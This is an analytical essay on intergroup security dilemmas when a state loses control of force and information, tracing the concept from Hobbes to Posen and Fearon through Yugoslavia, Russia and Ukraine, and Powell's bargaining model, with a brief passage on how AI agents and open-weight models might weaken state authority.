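# Security dilemmas between groups when AI weakens the state's control of force and information

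## What a security dilemma is and how a state prevents one

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to protect itself make others feel threatened, and their reaction can leave the first side less safe. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain why states that want peace still arm against each other. In the 1990s, political scientists applied it inside states, to the ethnic and religious groups left without a government when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up.

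Suppose two communities live in one province under one government. The police keep them apart when tempers rise, the courts hear their land disputes, and hardly anyone owns more than a hunting rifle. Then the government loses control. Police wages stop, the courts close, and the army depot outside town stands unguarded. Neither community wants a war, but each has to decide whether to take the weapons. According to Posen (1993), in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, a group in this position must ask whether its neighbours are a threat, how large the threat is, whether it will grow or fade, and whether anything must be done immediately. A community that leaves the weapons alone depends on its neighbours' restraint for its safety. If it takes the weapons, its neighbours will ask the same questions about it and have more reason to see it as a threat.

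### Central authority, anarchy and the state

The government in this example was a central authority, a body (normally the state) that can protect groups from each other, enforce their agreements and settle their disputes. Anarchy is the absence of such a body, and does not imply disorder. States live in anarchy because there is no world government, yet most pairs of states are at peace most of the time. Posen uses "emerging anarchy" for the period when a central authority is collapsing and groups become responsible for their own safety.

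The standard definition of a state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, argued that no list of purposes can define it, because what sets a state apart is its means. A state is a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. "Legitimate" here means only that people consider it so. Others may still use force, as a private guard does, but only as far as the state permits. The word "successfully" matters too: a government that issues decrees while militias hold the roads does not meet the definition. (Weber kept the word "anarchy" for a condition in which no institution used force at all. In writing on security dilemmas the trouble is usually that several bodies can use force and none stands above the others.)

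Weber's test has only two outcomes, and most of the interesting cases lie between them. To describe these cases, political scientists use the concept of state capacity, a state's ability to coerce, tax, administer and enforce law across its territory. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) divides it into extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity and administrative capacity. The paper estimates state capacity for each year from 1960 to 2015, for every state in a widely used political data set, and finds that the three parts are strongly interrelated. States that cannot collect taxes usually cannot police their provinces either. The concept deliberately excludes how rulers make decisions and whether their use of power is legitimate, so a high score does not by itself show that people are safe from the state. A minority may have more to fear from a capable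 state with hostile rulers than from a weak one.

The classic argument for having a state comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote with his own country's civil war in mind. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes starts by observing that people are equal enough that the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so strength alone keeps nobody safe. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, each has reason to distrust the other. The reasonable response is what Hobbes called "anticipation", or overpowering others before they become dangerous.

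A few conquerors, or the suspicion of a few, are enough to make everyone arm. Hobbes supposed that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, and that the rest, who would happily live "within modest bounds", cannot survive for long by defence alone. He also counted as war any period in which people know that others are ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary. He compared this to bad weather, which means an inclination to rain over several days and not just the showers. His remedy was a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe.

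### The broad and the narrow sense

Hobbes described the mechanism but did not name it. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on the concept's history, the political scientist John Herz coined the term, while the historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar concept at the same time and argued that statesmen had no prospect of overcoming the suspicion it described. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, located the dilemma wherever "groups live alongside each other without being organized into a higher unity". Such groups worry about attack or domination, so they acquire power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. Herz wrote of individuals and groups as well as states, so when later scholars applied the idea to ethnic conflict, they returned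 it to something like its original breadth.

The most cited version of the security dilemma concerns states. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined it as the problem that many of the things a state does to increase its own security reduce the security of others. His comparison with domestic life shows what a government contributes. A householder who fears burglary can put bars on the windows, avoid dark streets or move to a safer district without alarming anyone except a burglar. States mostly lack measures of this kind. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure", and Jervis did not doubt that Britain meant it. But a navy large enough to keep Britain's sea lanes open could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When the police stop coming, the two communities in the province move from the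 householder's position to Britain's. Armed men might stop an armed crowd that window bars would not, but they could also attack the next village.

The dilemma may be worse for groups than for states. Hobbes conceded that kings face each other like gladiators, weapons pointed, without bringing on their subjects the misery of life without government. One reason, according to Jervis, is that states are much harder to kill than people. A state that can survive being cheated or surprised can wait to see what the other side does, but one that a single blow could destroy has reason to attack at slight provocation. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent because the sea protected it, while Austria could not because it had strong powers all around it. A community of a few thousand people in a mixed province is more exposed than Austria was.

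Writers disagree about how much the term should cover. Posen uses it for any case in which what one side does to enhance its security produces reactions that can make it less secure. By this definition, two communities that stockpile rifles for twenty years and never fire one are in a security dilemma throughout. Lake and Rothchild (1996), in *Containing Fear*, think this definition combines several distinct problems. They point out that the spiral of arming arises because neither side can be sure what the other intends, and because neither can bind itself to use its weapons only in defence. The first problem is already called an information failure and the second a commitment problem, so they reserve "security dilemma" for the incentive to attack first. That incentive appears when surprise and mobility give an attacker an advantage, or when a settlement is hard to defend, so that even a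 group content with the status quo may attack to avoid being attacked.

The disagreement is more about terms than substance, since Posen also holds that an advantage to the attacker makes the dilemma more intense. But the choice of definition affects which cases count as security dilemmas. If our two communities lived on opposite ridges that were easy to defend and hard to attack, their arming would be a security dilemma only in the broad sense, and the prospects for peace would be fair. It is simplest to use "security dilemma" for the broad sense and "first-strike advantage" for the increase in a side's chance of winning when it attacks instead of being attacked. The claim that groups will attack out of fear then needs its own evidence, separate from the evidence that they will arm out of fear.

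### Three things it is easily confused with

The situation is a dilemma because the parties could live together. Glaser (1997) writes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that Jervis's theory explains competition and war between states whose goals are fundamentally compatible. A rough test is whether the two sides would stop arming, or at least slow down, if they could read each other's minds. In a security dilemma they would, because each would see that the other was frightened.

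In an arms race between real enemies it would not. Before 1914 Britain complained that the new German fleet was a weapon aimed at it, and Jervis judges the complaint half correct: the fleet was indeed an anti-British instrument. Better knowledge of German aims would have confirmed the British fear. (The half that the British missed was that their own navy already held German trade and colonies hostage.)

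Predation, which is violence for land, loot or office, is also not a security dilemma. A gang that burns out the next village to get its cattle is not afraid of the village. Hobbes separated those who "invade for gain" from those who fight for safety and those who fight for reputation, over a word or a smile. In practice, violence for gain is often hard to tell from violence for safety, partly because looters seldom describe themselves as looters and partly because, as Hobbes saw, a few of them are enough to frighten everyone else into arming.

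Preventive war is the concept closest to the security dilemma. A preventive attacker fights before the balance of power worsens, as when a community with a trained militia attacks while its neighbour is still recruiting. A preemptive attacker strikes first because it thinks an assault is imminent, as when a militia attacks at dawn because it expects its neighbour to attack at noon. Knowing the neighbour's current intentions might well stop the preemptive attack. It would do less to stop the preventive one, because the attacker may already know that its neighbour is peaceful today but fear what it will want once it is strong. As Jervis says of states, leaders cannot bind their successors. Both kinds of attack can grow out of a security dilemma, but preventive war requires a shift in power and can happen without any misunderstanding.

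### What the state does for rival groups

A working state heads all this off through three services, which Lake and Rothchild describe at different points of their argument.

The most obvious way a state prevents a security dilemma is by protecting people. As long as the police will come to the aid of either community, and both communities believe this, people can leave a neighbour's new rifle to the licensing office and don't need to arm themselves in response.

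States also enforce agreements. Groups that share a country live by a bargain over rights, political privileges and access to resources, which Lake and Rothchild call an ethnic contract. It may be written into a constitution or informally understood between leaders. Hobbes writes in *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, that covenants are "but words, and breath" and draw all their force from the public sword. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, makes the same point about states, which could commit themselves to using their weapons only for defence if it were not for anarchy. The two communities might gladly agree that nobody touches the depot. But with no one to punish the first to break in, each can rely on the agreement only as far as it trusts the other's character, and even less if one side expects to be much stronger next year.

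The remaining service is trusted communication and arbitration, which Lake and Rothchild count among the state's primary functions. Rival groups have good reasons to mislead each other. They exaggerate their strength to get better terms, hide aggressive plans to avoid blame, and conceal how they would fight because they would lose the advantage by revealing it. Lake and Rothchild argue that ethnic leaders will give a third party private information they would withhold from an adversary, partly to curry favour with it, and that a state can use its position to carry messages and settle disputes before suspicion hardens. Hobbes too gave the sovereign the right to decide controversies of fact as well as law. If nobody can establish who burned a barn, for example, each side acts on its own version of events, and each person falls back on what Hobbes called "private strength".

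Protection and enforcement can be called authority over force, and trusted communication and arbitration can be called authority over information. Authority over information is useful to rival groups because it gives them an account of events that both will accept. Censorship does not guarantee such an account. Hobbes wanted his sovereign to examine books before publication, but a government can control every newspaper in the country and still find that half the population disbelieves its account of a killing. Lake and Rothchild acknowledge that the state is not always neutral, and say that a partisan state has already lost part of its ability to perform these functions.

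Each kind of authority depends on the other. Hobbes warned that a sovereign who gives up the army gains nothing by keeping the courts, because nobody will carry out their judgments. Conversely, police who cannot find out who committed a shooting must either let it go unpunished or punish the shooter's whole community, and either choice will frighten somebody.

Groups also have to expect the state's services to last. Lake and Rothchild call state weakness a necessary precondition for violent ethnic conflict, but they add that groups may begin acting as if the state were weak when they only fear that it will be. This is plausible, but if fear of future weakness counts as weakness, the theory is harder to test, because one can find some such fear before almost any war.

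Artificial intelligence could affect both kinds of authority. The two recent developments that matter most are AI agents and open-weight models. AI agents are programs built on AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Given a goal, they search for information, write and run software, and operate accounts or machines. Open-weight models are AI models that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, because the developer has released their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how they behave. After release, the developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. Together, agents and open-weight models might let a small group do work that used to take a large organisation, including some kinds of attack, without the state seeing it. AI also makes convincing fake recordings easy to produce, which could leave two frightened communities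 with no evidence that both believe. But police forces, tax offices and courts can use the same technology, and a state that knows more about its territory may control it more firmly.

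## Emerging anarchy: how groups come to fear each other when a state collapses

When Posen wrote his article, the communist federations were breaking up in very different ways. Serbs and Slovenes had fought briefly. Serbs, Croats and Bosnian Muslims were at open war, Armenians and Azeris seemed set for years of attrition, and Russians and Ukrainians were getting along fairly well. Posen objected that the popular explanation, that communism had suppressed ancient hatreds, could not account for so much variation. He looked instead at each group's strategic position: how strong its neighbours seemed, how exposed its own people were, and whether its position would improve or worsen with time. Where these problems are severe, he argued, it takes "very little nationalist rabble-rousing" to make a situation dangerous.

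### Why a neighbour's solidarity looks like a threat

A group can learn little about whether its neighbours are dangerous by looking at their forces, because groups that have just lost their state mostly have infantry, which can attack as well as defend, plus whatever heavier equipment they can inherit or steal. Posen doubts that anyone could ever reliably tell offensive land forces from defensive ones. Finland, Sweden and Switzerland were known for defensive armies because they relied on infantry, but they looked harmless largely because their most plausible enemy was the much larger Soviet Union. The same troops could have attacked a country of their own size.

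With weapons this simple, a group's strength depends on how many people will fight for it and how hard. That depends on cohesion, the members' sense of belonging together. Since the French Revolution, soldiers and scholars have regarded strong national identity as a source of fighting power, and Posen concludes that the "groupness" of ethnic and religious communities gives each of them some offensive capability. A group can therefore alarm its neighbours without acquiring any weapons. A language revival or a mass commemoration may be purely cultural to the people who take part, but neighbours may see it as a sign of how many fighters the group could raise.

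Posen thinks that new leaders, responsible for their people's defence for the first time, will judge neighbouring groups by whether they could take the offensive if called upon, not by whether they currently want to. He grants that groups with a strong identity usually want to keep outsiders out rather than absorb them, which might make their cohesion seem reassuring, but he does not expect new leaders to rely on this.

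Groups will also ask how their neighbours behaved the last time nobody restrained them. The question is sensible, but the evidence is unreliable. The old regime probably suppressed or manipulated the record of earlier rivalries to protect its own rule. Families kept their own accounts, which became more exaggerated as they were retold. Because these accounts were mostly oral, each side has trouble finding out how the other remembers the same events. As the central government weakens, politicians competing for power use these stories in speeches to rouse people. Each group will therefore probably assume the worst about its neighbours. It responds by using politicised history and news reports that overstate the danger to strengthen its own cohesion, and its neighbours see this and do the same.

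### Why attack looks better than defence

In Posen's account, the collapse of an empire often leaves some members of a group in "islands", settlements surrounded by another group's population. If an island is open to siege and impossible to hold, the group's members elsewhere may decide that only a fast offensive can save it. The surrounding population may also come to see the islanders as a fifth column to control or expel. A fast offensive is unnecessary if the island is large and defensible, or close to a powerful homeland that could rescue it later.

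Where groups live intermixed, attackers have a further advantage. If they want to make an area homogeneous, they have to drive out the other group's civilians, and a few men with machine guns and mortars can terrify many people into leaving. Posen argues that such bands attack rather than stay home to protect their own villages because they have too few men to defend them. A band of thirty, for example, is large enough to attack a village it chooses but too small to guard forty.

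These bands can start a war that most of their own people do not want. Because they are small and fanatical, leaders struggle to control them and can deny responsibility for what they do. To the victims, a raid seems to confirm their fears about the other group. Posen thinks nearly every society contains some people ready for violence, so he treats the rapid appearance of organised bands, rather than the presence of such people, as the sign of trouble.

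Steve Saideman, a political scientist who was developing a similar idea at the same time, thinks this picture is too military. On the academic blog Duck of Minerva, he argues that intermixed groups may be deterred from attacking because each has people within the other's reach. In his version, groups compete above all for control of the government, because the state's power to coerce is the greatest threat to any of them. On policy, Posen's reasoning tends to favour separating populations, while Saideman's emphasises who commands the army and police.

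Posen adds that outsiders can make attack more attractive without meaning to. The United Nations generally negotiates ceasefires. A ceasefire protects the gains of whoever has done best so far, so a group that expects one has reason to take what it can beforehand.

### Windows of opportunity and unguarded depots

Groups leaving a collapsed state also have to build new states, and they do so at different speeds. One may inherit ministries, foreign currency and arms factories while another has to start with volunteers. A group that is ahead and expects to stay ahead can wait. If it expects the others to catch up, it has a motive for preventive war. Posen calls this period of advantage a window of opportunity. (James Fearon later showed formally why a shift in power can prevent even a bargain that both sides would like.) Only one side can be better off fighting early, but the calculation is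 so complicated that both may believe they would be.

Stolen weapons can change the balance quickly. Where arms are scarce, even a small depot is worth raiding, especially for the weaker side, which gives the stronger side a reason to get there first. Conscription makes this worse if the old army trained men from every group, because the raiders know which weapons to take and how to move and use them, and can add them to their forces at once. In the province with the unguarded depot, the two communities' choices about whether to seize it therefore affect later raids too, since whoever takes the first depot is better placed to take the second.

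Groups must also guess who will come to their aid and when. Alliances may be unspoken, and allies may be busy elsewhere. Posen observes that anyone with a shortwave radio could follow the world's other crises, and that a group planning an attack might act while the great powers and the UN were occupied with those crises.

### Serbs and Croats

All of these conditions were present in Yugoslavia. The country lost roughly a million people during the Second World War, when the Ustashe, a Croatian fascist movement, ruled Croatia under Nazi sponsorship. Posen cites estimates of nearly 500,000 Serbian dead, most of them murdered civilians, and some 200,000 Croatian dead. Serbs therefore had reason to fear an independent Croatia. Croats had suffered at the hands of Serbian nationalist fighters and had lived in a state that Serbs largely dominated, and in 1971 they had seen a purge of Croatian communists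 who favoured autonomy. The Yugoslav military system had trained most men to fight and distributed infantry weapons across the country.

The Serbs in Croatia lived in scattered pockets that only an offensive from Serbia could rescue. Serbs outnumbered Croats by about two to one and had better access to the federal army's equipment, but Croatia was slightly richer and seemed better at finding allies. Serbia also had a reason to attack early, since it could expect its advantage to shrink as Croatia acquired an army and international recognition.

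In 1990, Croats and Serbs each took precautions that looked threatening to the other. In the spring, the Croatian authorities downgraded local Serbs from a constituent nation of the republic to a minority, asked them to take a loyalty oath, and began to replace Serbian policemen with Croats. In August, Serbs in Dalmatia held a referendum on cultural autonomy and put up armed roadblocks to protect it. By October, the Yugoslav army was impounding the heavy weapons of Croatia's territorial defence forces, and the Croats hurried their own preparations. Posen thinks the Croats would have done better militarily to delay secession until they were stronger. They probably went ahead because they expected arrest or worse if they waited, and perhaps because they overestimated how much Germany would help.

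Posen's account of why each side was afraid is convincing. It is less conclusive about why they fought, because some of the same facts fit other explanations. Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader, had already stripped Kosovo and Vojvodina of their autonomy, and other scholars trace the war to ambitious politicians and armed looters more than to mutual fear. Posen acknowledges that nationalist leaders had short-term reasons to stir people up, but he argues that the situation they were inflaming was already dangerous.

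### Acting before the state has failed

The dates in Posen's account don't fit the phrase "emerging anarchy" well. In 1990 Yugoslavia still had a federal government and a large army, and Croatia did not declare independence until June 1991. The two sides were responding more to what they expected after the state was gone than to its absence.

Lake and Rothchild hold that a sufficiently frightening future is enough to make groups act. The groups' reaction can then bring about the state failure they feared. A group that expects the government to stop arbitrating has less reason to tell it the truth and more reason to collect weapons. The government then knows less and controls less, so other groups lose confidence in it too. Lake and Rothchild add that a government that rules mainly by open force may look strong but be weak, because it lacks the authority to get its way by other means.

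Institutions can also lose their value before anyone abolishes them. Lake and Rothchild list safeguards that keep relations between groups stable, such as vetoes, power-sharing, minority control of important economic assets and a mixed police force. Croatia had maintained an ethnic balance in its forces before Yugoslavia broke up. When the new authorities began replacing Serbian policemen, local Serbs could see what protection to expect before the state collapsed. Fear of a future state can have the same effect without any violence. Lake and Rothchild explain the attachment of Northern Ireland's Protestants to the United Kingdom partly by the fact that they would be a minority in a united Ireland.

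This refinement makes the theory more realistic, but Lake and Rothchild concede that it also makes ethnic conflict especially hard to forecast, both for the groups themselves and for outsiders. The theory does not predict war from every quarrel in a divided country. Belgium is highly polarised but peaceful, which they attribute partly to a state strong enough to keep such fears from taking hold, and Czechs and Slovaks dissolved their federation by agreement. To show that expected state weakness caused a war, a researcher needs evidence from before the war that groups expected the state to weaken and acted on that expectation. The roadblocks and impounded weapons in Croatia provide some evidence of this kind.

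### Why Posen expected Russia and Ukraine to stay calmer

Posen compared Yugoslavia with the case of Russia and Ukraine, where he thought the security dilemma was "not particularly intense". About 12 million Russians lived in Ukraine, 21 percent of the population. Many lived near the Russian border, many served in Ukraine's new army, and they were not in small, isolated pockets. Russia had at least three times Ukraine's population and wealth, so it could expect to be able to rescue them later if needed and had little reason to attack right away.

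The histories were also less frightening. Russians and Ukrainians had not fought a large war within memory, there were no reports of nationalist gangs attacking Russians, and most of Ukraine's Russians had voted for independence. The worst memory was the famine of the early 1930s, which killed millions, but Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, blamed it on the Bolsheviks. Posen warned that this could change if Russian nationalists talked of subordinating Ukraine. One parliamentary leader had already done so, telling the Ukrainian ambassador that the alternative to reunion was war.

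Nuclear weapons were the remaining reason for calm. Russia had most of the Soviet arsenal, which made large-scale violence against Russians in Ukraine very risky. The warheads in Ukraine were probably under Russian technical control, but a Russian attack might lead Ukrainians to seize them, and Ukraine had many former Soviet officers who knew how they worked. Neither side could be sure how such a crisis would end. Nuclear weapons also made group cohesion less threatening, because patriotic infantry don't help destroy the other side's missiles.

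Posen therefore wanted the West to stretch the withdrawal of nuclear weapons from Ukraine over the longest period that the arms-control treaties allowed, while others wanted to remove them quickly. Without the weapons, he argued, Ukraine would have to rely on nationalism to motivate an outnumbered army, and Russian nationalists might become "much more assertive" once the last weapon was gone. He thought Western promises would be a poor substitute. The American guarantee to West Germany had been credible mainly because more than 300,000 American troops and thousands of tactical nuclear weapons backed it.

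He named other signs to watch for: violent bands in eastern Ukraine, the removal of Russians from Ukraine's army while Russia's own forces declined, a much faster economic recovery in Ukraine than in Russia, and Ukraine finding powerful allies while Russia was isolated. If the balance shifted in these ways, Russians might start to consider preventive action.

### What happened after the weapons left

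Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons faster than Posen advised. Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) describe the sequence in *The Disintegration of the USSR*, a discussion of the historian Mariana Budjeryn's book on the subject. The tactical weapons were in Russia by May 1992, leaving some 1,900 strategic warheads. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to transfer these in return for reactor fuel, American money for dismantling the missiles, and security assurances. Russia, Britain and the United States signed the assurances that December in the Budapest Memorandum, and the last warheads left in June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

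The warning looks prophetic given this record, and it was unusual at the time. Budjeryn found no widespread worry in Kyiv in the early 1990s that Russia would start a major war. The most outspoken advocate of keeping the weapons seemed more interested in deterring the United States than Russia.

It is less clear how far the weapons would have protected Ukraine. According to Budjeryn, Russia had operational control of launches, and Kravchuk's request for a "blocking button" to veto them proved technically infeasible. But retired Russian officers told Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, that Ukrainian personnel had sole custody of the stored warheads. If so, the seizure that Posen imagined was possible, although Ukraine would still have needed expensive new infrastructure to maintain a deterrent. Pifer also thinks that if Ukraine had kept the weapons,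 it would have lost its Western partnerships and much of its aid during a severe economic contraction.

The timing also weakens the forecast, because Russia seized Crimea nearly eighteen years after the last warhead left Ukraine. The absence of nuclear weapons may have made an invasion possible, but it cannot explain why Russia chose 2014. Posen also seems to have been partly wrong about the origins of Ukrainian hostility. He expected Ukraine to turn to nationalism to make up for its lost deterrent, whereas Rivera (2024), in *Orthodoxy, Empire, and Security*, attributes the anti-Russian turn in Ukrainian identity and politics to Moscow's policies after the 2014 revolution.

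Besides, Posen's forecast held up best on deterrence. He had observed that Ukraine's promise to disarm gave even nationalist Russians a reason to postpone aggression until it was safer. Aggression postponed for that reason is not driven by fear of Ukraine's weapons.

### Was 2014 a security dilemma?

Some of the conditions for a security dilemma existed in Ukraine in early 2014. That February, after months of protest and the deaths of 121 people, President Viktor Yanukovych left Kyiv and parliament installed a new government. The *Report on the human rights situation in Ukraine* (2014), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), records that on 23 February the new parliamentary majority tried to repeal the law protecting minority languages, which Russian speakers saw as hostile. On 2 March, the acting president refused to sign the repeal. Ethnic Russians in the east feared that the central government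 did not represent them. This resembles Saideman's version of the dilemma, in which people worry about who controls the state, more than Posen's, which concerns scattered settlements of one group among another.

But the danger to them was much smaller than the fear. OHCHR found some attacks on ethnic Russians, "neither systematic nor widespread". It also found that greatly exaggerated stories of harassment were "systematically used to create a climate of fear" in Crimea, in a passage of the same report quoted in The Moscow Times' *U.N. Finds Fear-Mongering by Pro-Russians in Ukraine* (2014). By the time the language bill had failed, unidentified armed men had taken over strategic sites on the peninsula and Russia's upper house had authorised the use of force to protect Russian speakers. People in Crimea may have been sincerely afraid, but that does not show that the Russian government sent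 soldiers out of fear for their safety.

Posen himself had given a reason to doubt it in a 1993 footnote, which described Russian motives for wanting Crimea other than a group's fear for its survival. He wrote that Russian nationalists were unlikely to fear for the Russians of Crimea, who were a clear majority in a defensible place. They wanted the peninsula because they regarded its conquest from the Turks as a national achievement. He also saw a strategic interest, since Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet would let Russia dominate Ukraine's seaborne trade from Odessa.

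### Was 2022?

The case for a security motive is stronger in 2022, and Posen has made it himself. In *Putin's Preventive War*, Posen (2025) argues that Russia invaded at least partly to stop Ukraine from joining NATO, which would have put American power along nearly 2,300 kilometres of Russia's land and sea border. Western training and arms were improving Ukraine's forces, so acting would become harder each year. This closely matches the warning sign he described three decades earlier, a Ukraine with powerful allies abroad. He thinks the 2014 attack was probably preventive too, and notes that it spurred the military cooperation that later alarmed Russia.

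How to interpret that sequence depends on why Russia acted in 2014. If it wanted to make itself safer, Western support for Ukraine and the invasion of 2022 look like a security dilemma in the broad sense, with each side's precautions provoking the other's. If it wanted territory, Ukraine was arming against a country that had just attacked it, and its fear was not a mistake that better information could have corrected. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, bases his advice to policymakers on this distinction between insecure and greedy states. He treats deterrence as the standard policy towards a greedy state, but says that policymakers dealing with an insecure one must take the security dilemma into account.

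In an interview for The International Security Podcast's *Putin's Preventive War* (2025), Posen argues that greed is not enough to explain Russia's war in Ukraine, because a committed imperialist would have taken far more of the country in 2014, when its army was in terrible condition. This is a fair point against the idea that Vladimir Putin would take whatever he could at any time. But it counts equally against an urgent security motive, since a government that feared a stronger Ukraine also had good reason to attack while Ukraine was weak.

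In *Correspondence* (Goldgeier, Taylor and Posen 2026), James Goldgeier and Brian Taylor reject the view that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a preventive war. They argue that Ukraine was not on a path to NATO membership in 2021 and 2022, and that the German chancellor had told Putin it would not join within thirty years. They also cite reports that Putin turned down peace terms that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO. In their view, he wanted political control of a country he did not regard as a real nation. Posen replies that the war probably had several causes, and that a great power would hardly ignore the strongest alliance in history moving closer.

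Hughes (2023) explains in *Plan Z* that almost every suggested motive would lead Russia to oppose Ukraine joining NATO. A government afraid of NATO would want to keep it away, and so would a government that planned to conquer Ukraine. Hughes therefore looks at where the explanations differ. If Russia mainly wanted security, it should have sincerely sought concessions through diplomacy before the war, and its army should have tried to force Ukraine into neutrality. If it wanted to rule Ukraine, its diplomacy would have been a deception, and its army would have tried to take Kyiv and replace the government. Hughes finds the evidence more consistent with an aim to rule Ukraine. Posen's own description of the opening plan, a quick coup in Kyiv followed by a change of government, also fits that aim.

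Rivera takes a position between the two. He believes that Putin's ideas about Russian and Ukrainian unity were the underlying cause, but that Putin also feared an attack from Ukraine, rather than from NATO. Kyiv had promised to recover Crimea, and its army was improving. Putin had said in 2015 that "if a fight is inevitable, it pays to strike first". The fear may have been real, but it was a fear of losing territory Russia had taken, and Russia could have removed the danger by giving Crimea back.

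Posen's 1993 argument is also hard to reconcile with his later one. He wrote then that Russia's nuclear weapons should keep reducing its incentives for defensively motivated preventive war, even if the other conditions for peace changed. Russia still had those weapons in 2022, so either he had overestimated their effect or the war was not mainly defensive. He now suggests that Russia feared precise conventional strikes from Ukrainian territory on its command systems and early-warning radars, which might endanger its nuclear deterrent. Hughes answers that American missiles could already reach every part of Russia, and that Putin had publicly expressed confidence in Russia's ability to retaliate. Posen's 2025 article cannot settle the matter because, according to its abstract, it takes the theory of preventive war as valid and uses it to interpret uncertain facts.

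On balance, the seizure of Crimea does not look like a security dilemma. The 2022 invasion may have been partly preventive, but the evidence is stronger that its main aim was conquest. Even if Posen's reading is right, the war was between two functioning states, one of them a nuclear power. It therefore offers little evidence of how communities behave when their government disappears, and Posen's account of Yugoslavia remains the better guide to that.

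### The place of technology

Posen says almost nothing about how new technology might change this. He notes that technology usually affects all sides, whereas geography makes attack attractive to particular groups for particular reasons, and he considers geography more important when empires collapse. He adds that technology has clearly determined the balance between attack and defence only in rare cases, such as the First World War, and that even then soldiers and statesmen often failed to appreciate its impact. He therefore sets technology aside, "with one exception: nuclear weapons".

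This was a reasonable simplification for militias that had much the same rifles and mortars. It would be less reasonable if one group could obtain an important capability well before its neighbours, or if a new tool made it harder to tell who had carried out a raid. Leaders who misjudge a weapon may still go to war over what they believe it can do. Posen's article treats nuclear weapons as an exception because they reduced the military value of cohesion, which is central to its argument. It leaves open whether AI would also be an exception.

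## Why promises fail when power is shifting

Fear alone does not explain a war, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. Suppose the two communities in the province with the unguarded depot dispute its revenue. One has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the revenue. By fighting, the stronger community can expect on average 48 percent of the present revenue (60 percent of the remaining 80), and the weaker one 32 percent. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger community between 48 and 68 percent therefore leaves both better off than war.

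Fearon's 1995 article centers on why two sides fight when both would lose less by agreeing on the eventual outcome without fighting. He argues that this is puzzling even when leaders chose war as a worthwhile gamble, though many scholars find only unwanted wars puzzling. In his view, anarchy explains why nothing stops a group from using force, but not why the group would choose force when a less damaging option exists. He makes the same objection to the security dilemma. If a group foresaw that its arming would provoke an attack, it is unclear why it did not bargain instead. If it did not foresee this, it is unclear why the two sides could not clear up the misunderstanding by talking.

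Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that having a prize that can't be divided does not by itself explain why groups fight. Suppose two communities claim the same hilltop shrine, and half a shrine is no use to either. They could draw lots for it, with the same odds that each would have in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw may refuse to hand the shrine over. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the expense of a court case only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

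The two remaining explanations are that one side may know something about its own strength or determination that it cannot credibly reveal, and that the sides may be unable to commit to a bargain they both prefer to war. Powell thinks that formal theorists have relied too much on the first. He argues that Britain became readier to fight as it learned more about Hitler's demands, so a lack of information about them does not explain why it went to war in 1939.

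### A majority that cannot bind itself

Fearon applied the commitment explanation to ethnic war in a 1994 conference paper and a 1998 book chapter. *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (Fearon 2004) summarises the argument that a civil war can begin when a minority expects military power to shift towards the state, because the minority then cannot believe the government's promises of regional autonomy or other protection.

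Suppose the larger community in the province forms a government and offers the smaller one its own schools, its own police and a fixed share of the revenue. The government has few trained soldiers and the smaller community has raided the depot, so breaking the promise now would be foolish. In a few years, the government will have an army and a working tax office. It could then take back what it conceded, and the leaders who made the promise may no longer be in office. The smaller community has to choose between fighting now, while it has a fair chance, and accepting a deal whose later terms depend on the goodwill of a future government. It may choose war even if neither side hates the other, the government is sincere and both sides agree on the odds.

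Croatia's Serbs were in a similar position in 1990. A chapter in *Understanding Civil War* describes how Franjo Tudjman's nationalist party won a majority in the April elections, and how the Serbs of the Krajina region responded that if Croatia could secede from Yugoslavia, they should be able to secede from Croatia. A promise of autonomy would have depended on the restraint of a government that was already replacing Serbian policemen and could expect to grow stronger. This fits Fearon's argument well, although it does not prove that the Serbs would have accepted an enforceable promise.

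Outsiders might supply the missing guarantee, but *Enforcing Alone*, an article on settling ethnic conflicts, points out that governments can object to such help as a violation of their sovereignty. The new government could also offer more. Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising power does not want a war while it is weak, so it should be willing to make enough concessions, now and later, that the other side prefers peace. This works unless there is a limit to what it can credibly offer, and Powell's article calculates that limit.

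### How large a shift is too large

Suppose that players 1 and 2 divide a revenue of one unit every year. A unit next year is worth w units today, where w is a little less than 1. All present and future revenue together is then worth

B = 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w).

Either player can fight at any time and secure an expected share of this total. Let M₁(t) be what player 1 can expect from fighting in year t, and M₂(t) what player 2 can expect. Because war destroys something, M₁(t) and M₂(t) add up to less than B.

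Player 1 is weak today but will be stronger next year. To keep the peace, it must offer player 2 at least M₂(t). It can hand over the whole of this year's revenue, which is 1. It can also promise future revenue, but only as much as it will still be willing to give up next year, when it could get M₁(t + 1) by fighting. The most it can credibly offer today is therefore

1 + w[B − M₁(t + 1)].

If M₂(t) is greater than this, player 2 prefers to fight. Since B equals 1 + wB, rearranging gives Powell's condition:

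wM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Bargaining fails when player 1's power grows by more in a single period (the left side) than the surplus that peace saves (the right side). That surplus is everything there is to divide minus what the two players could get by fighting.

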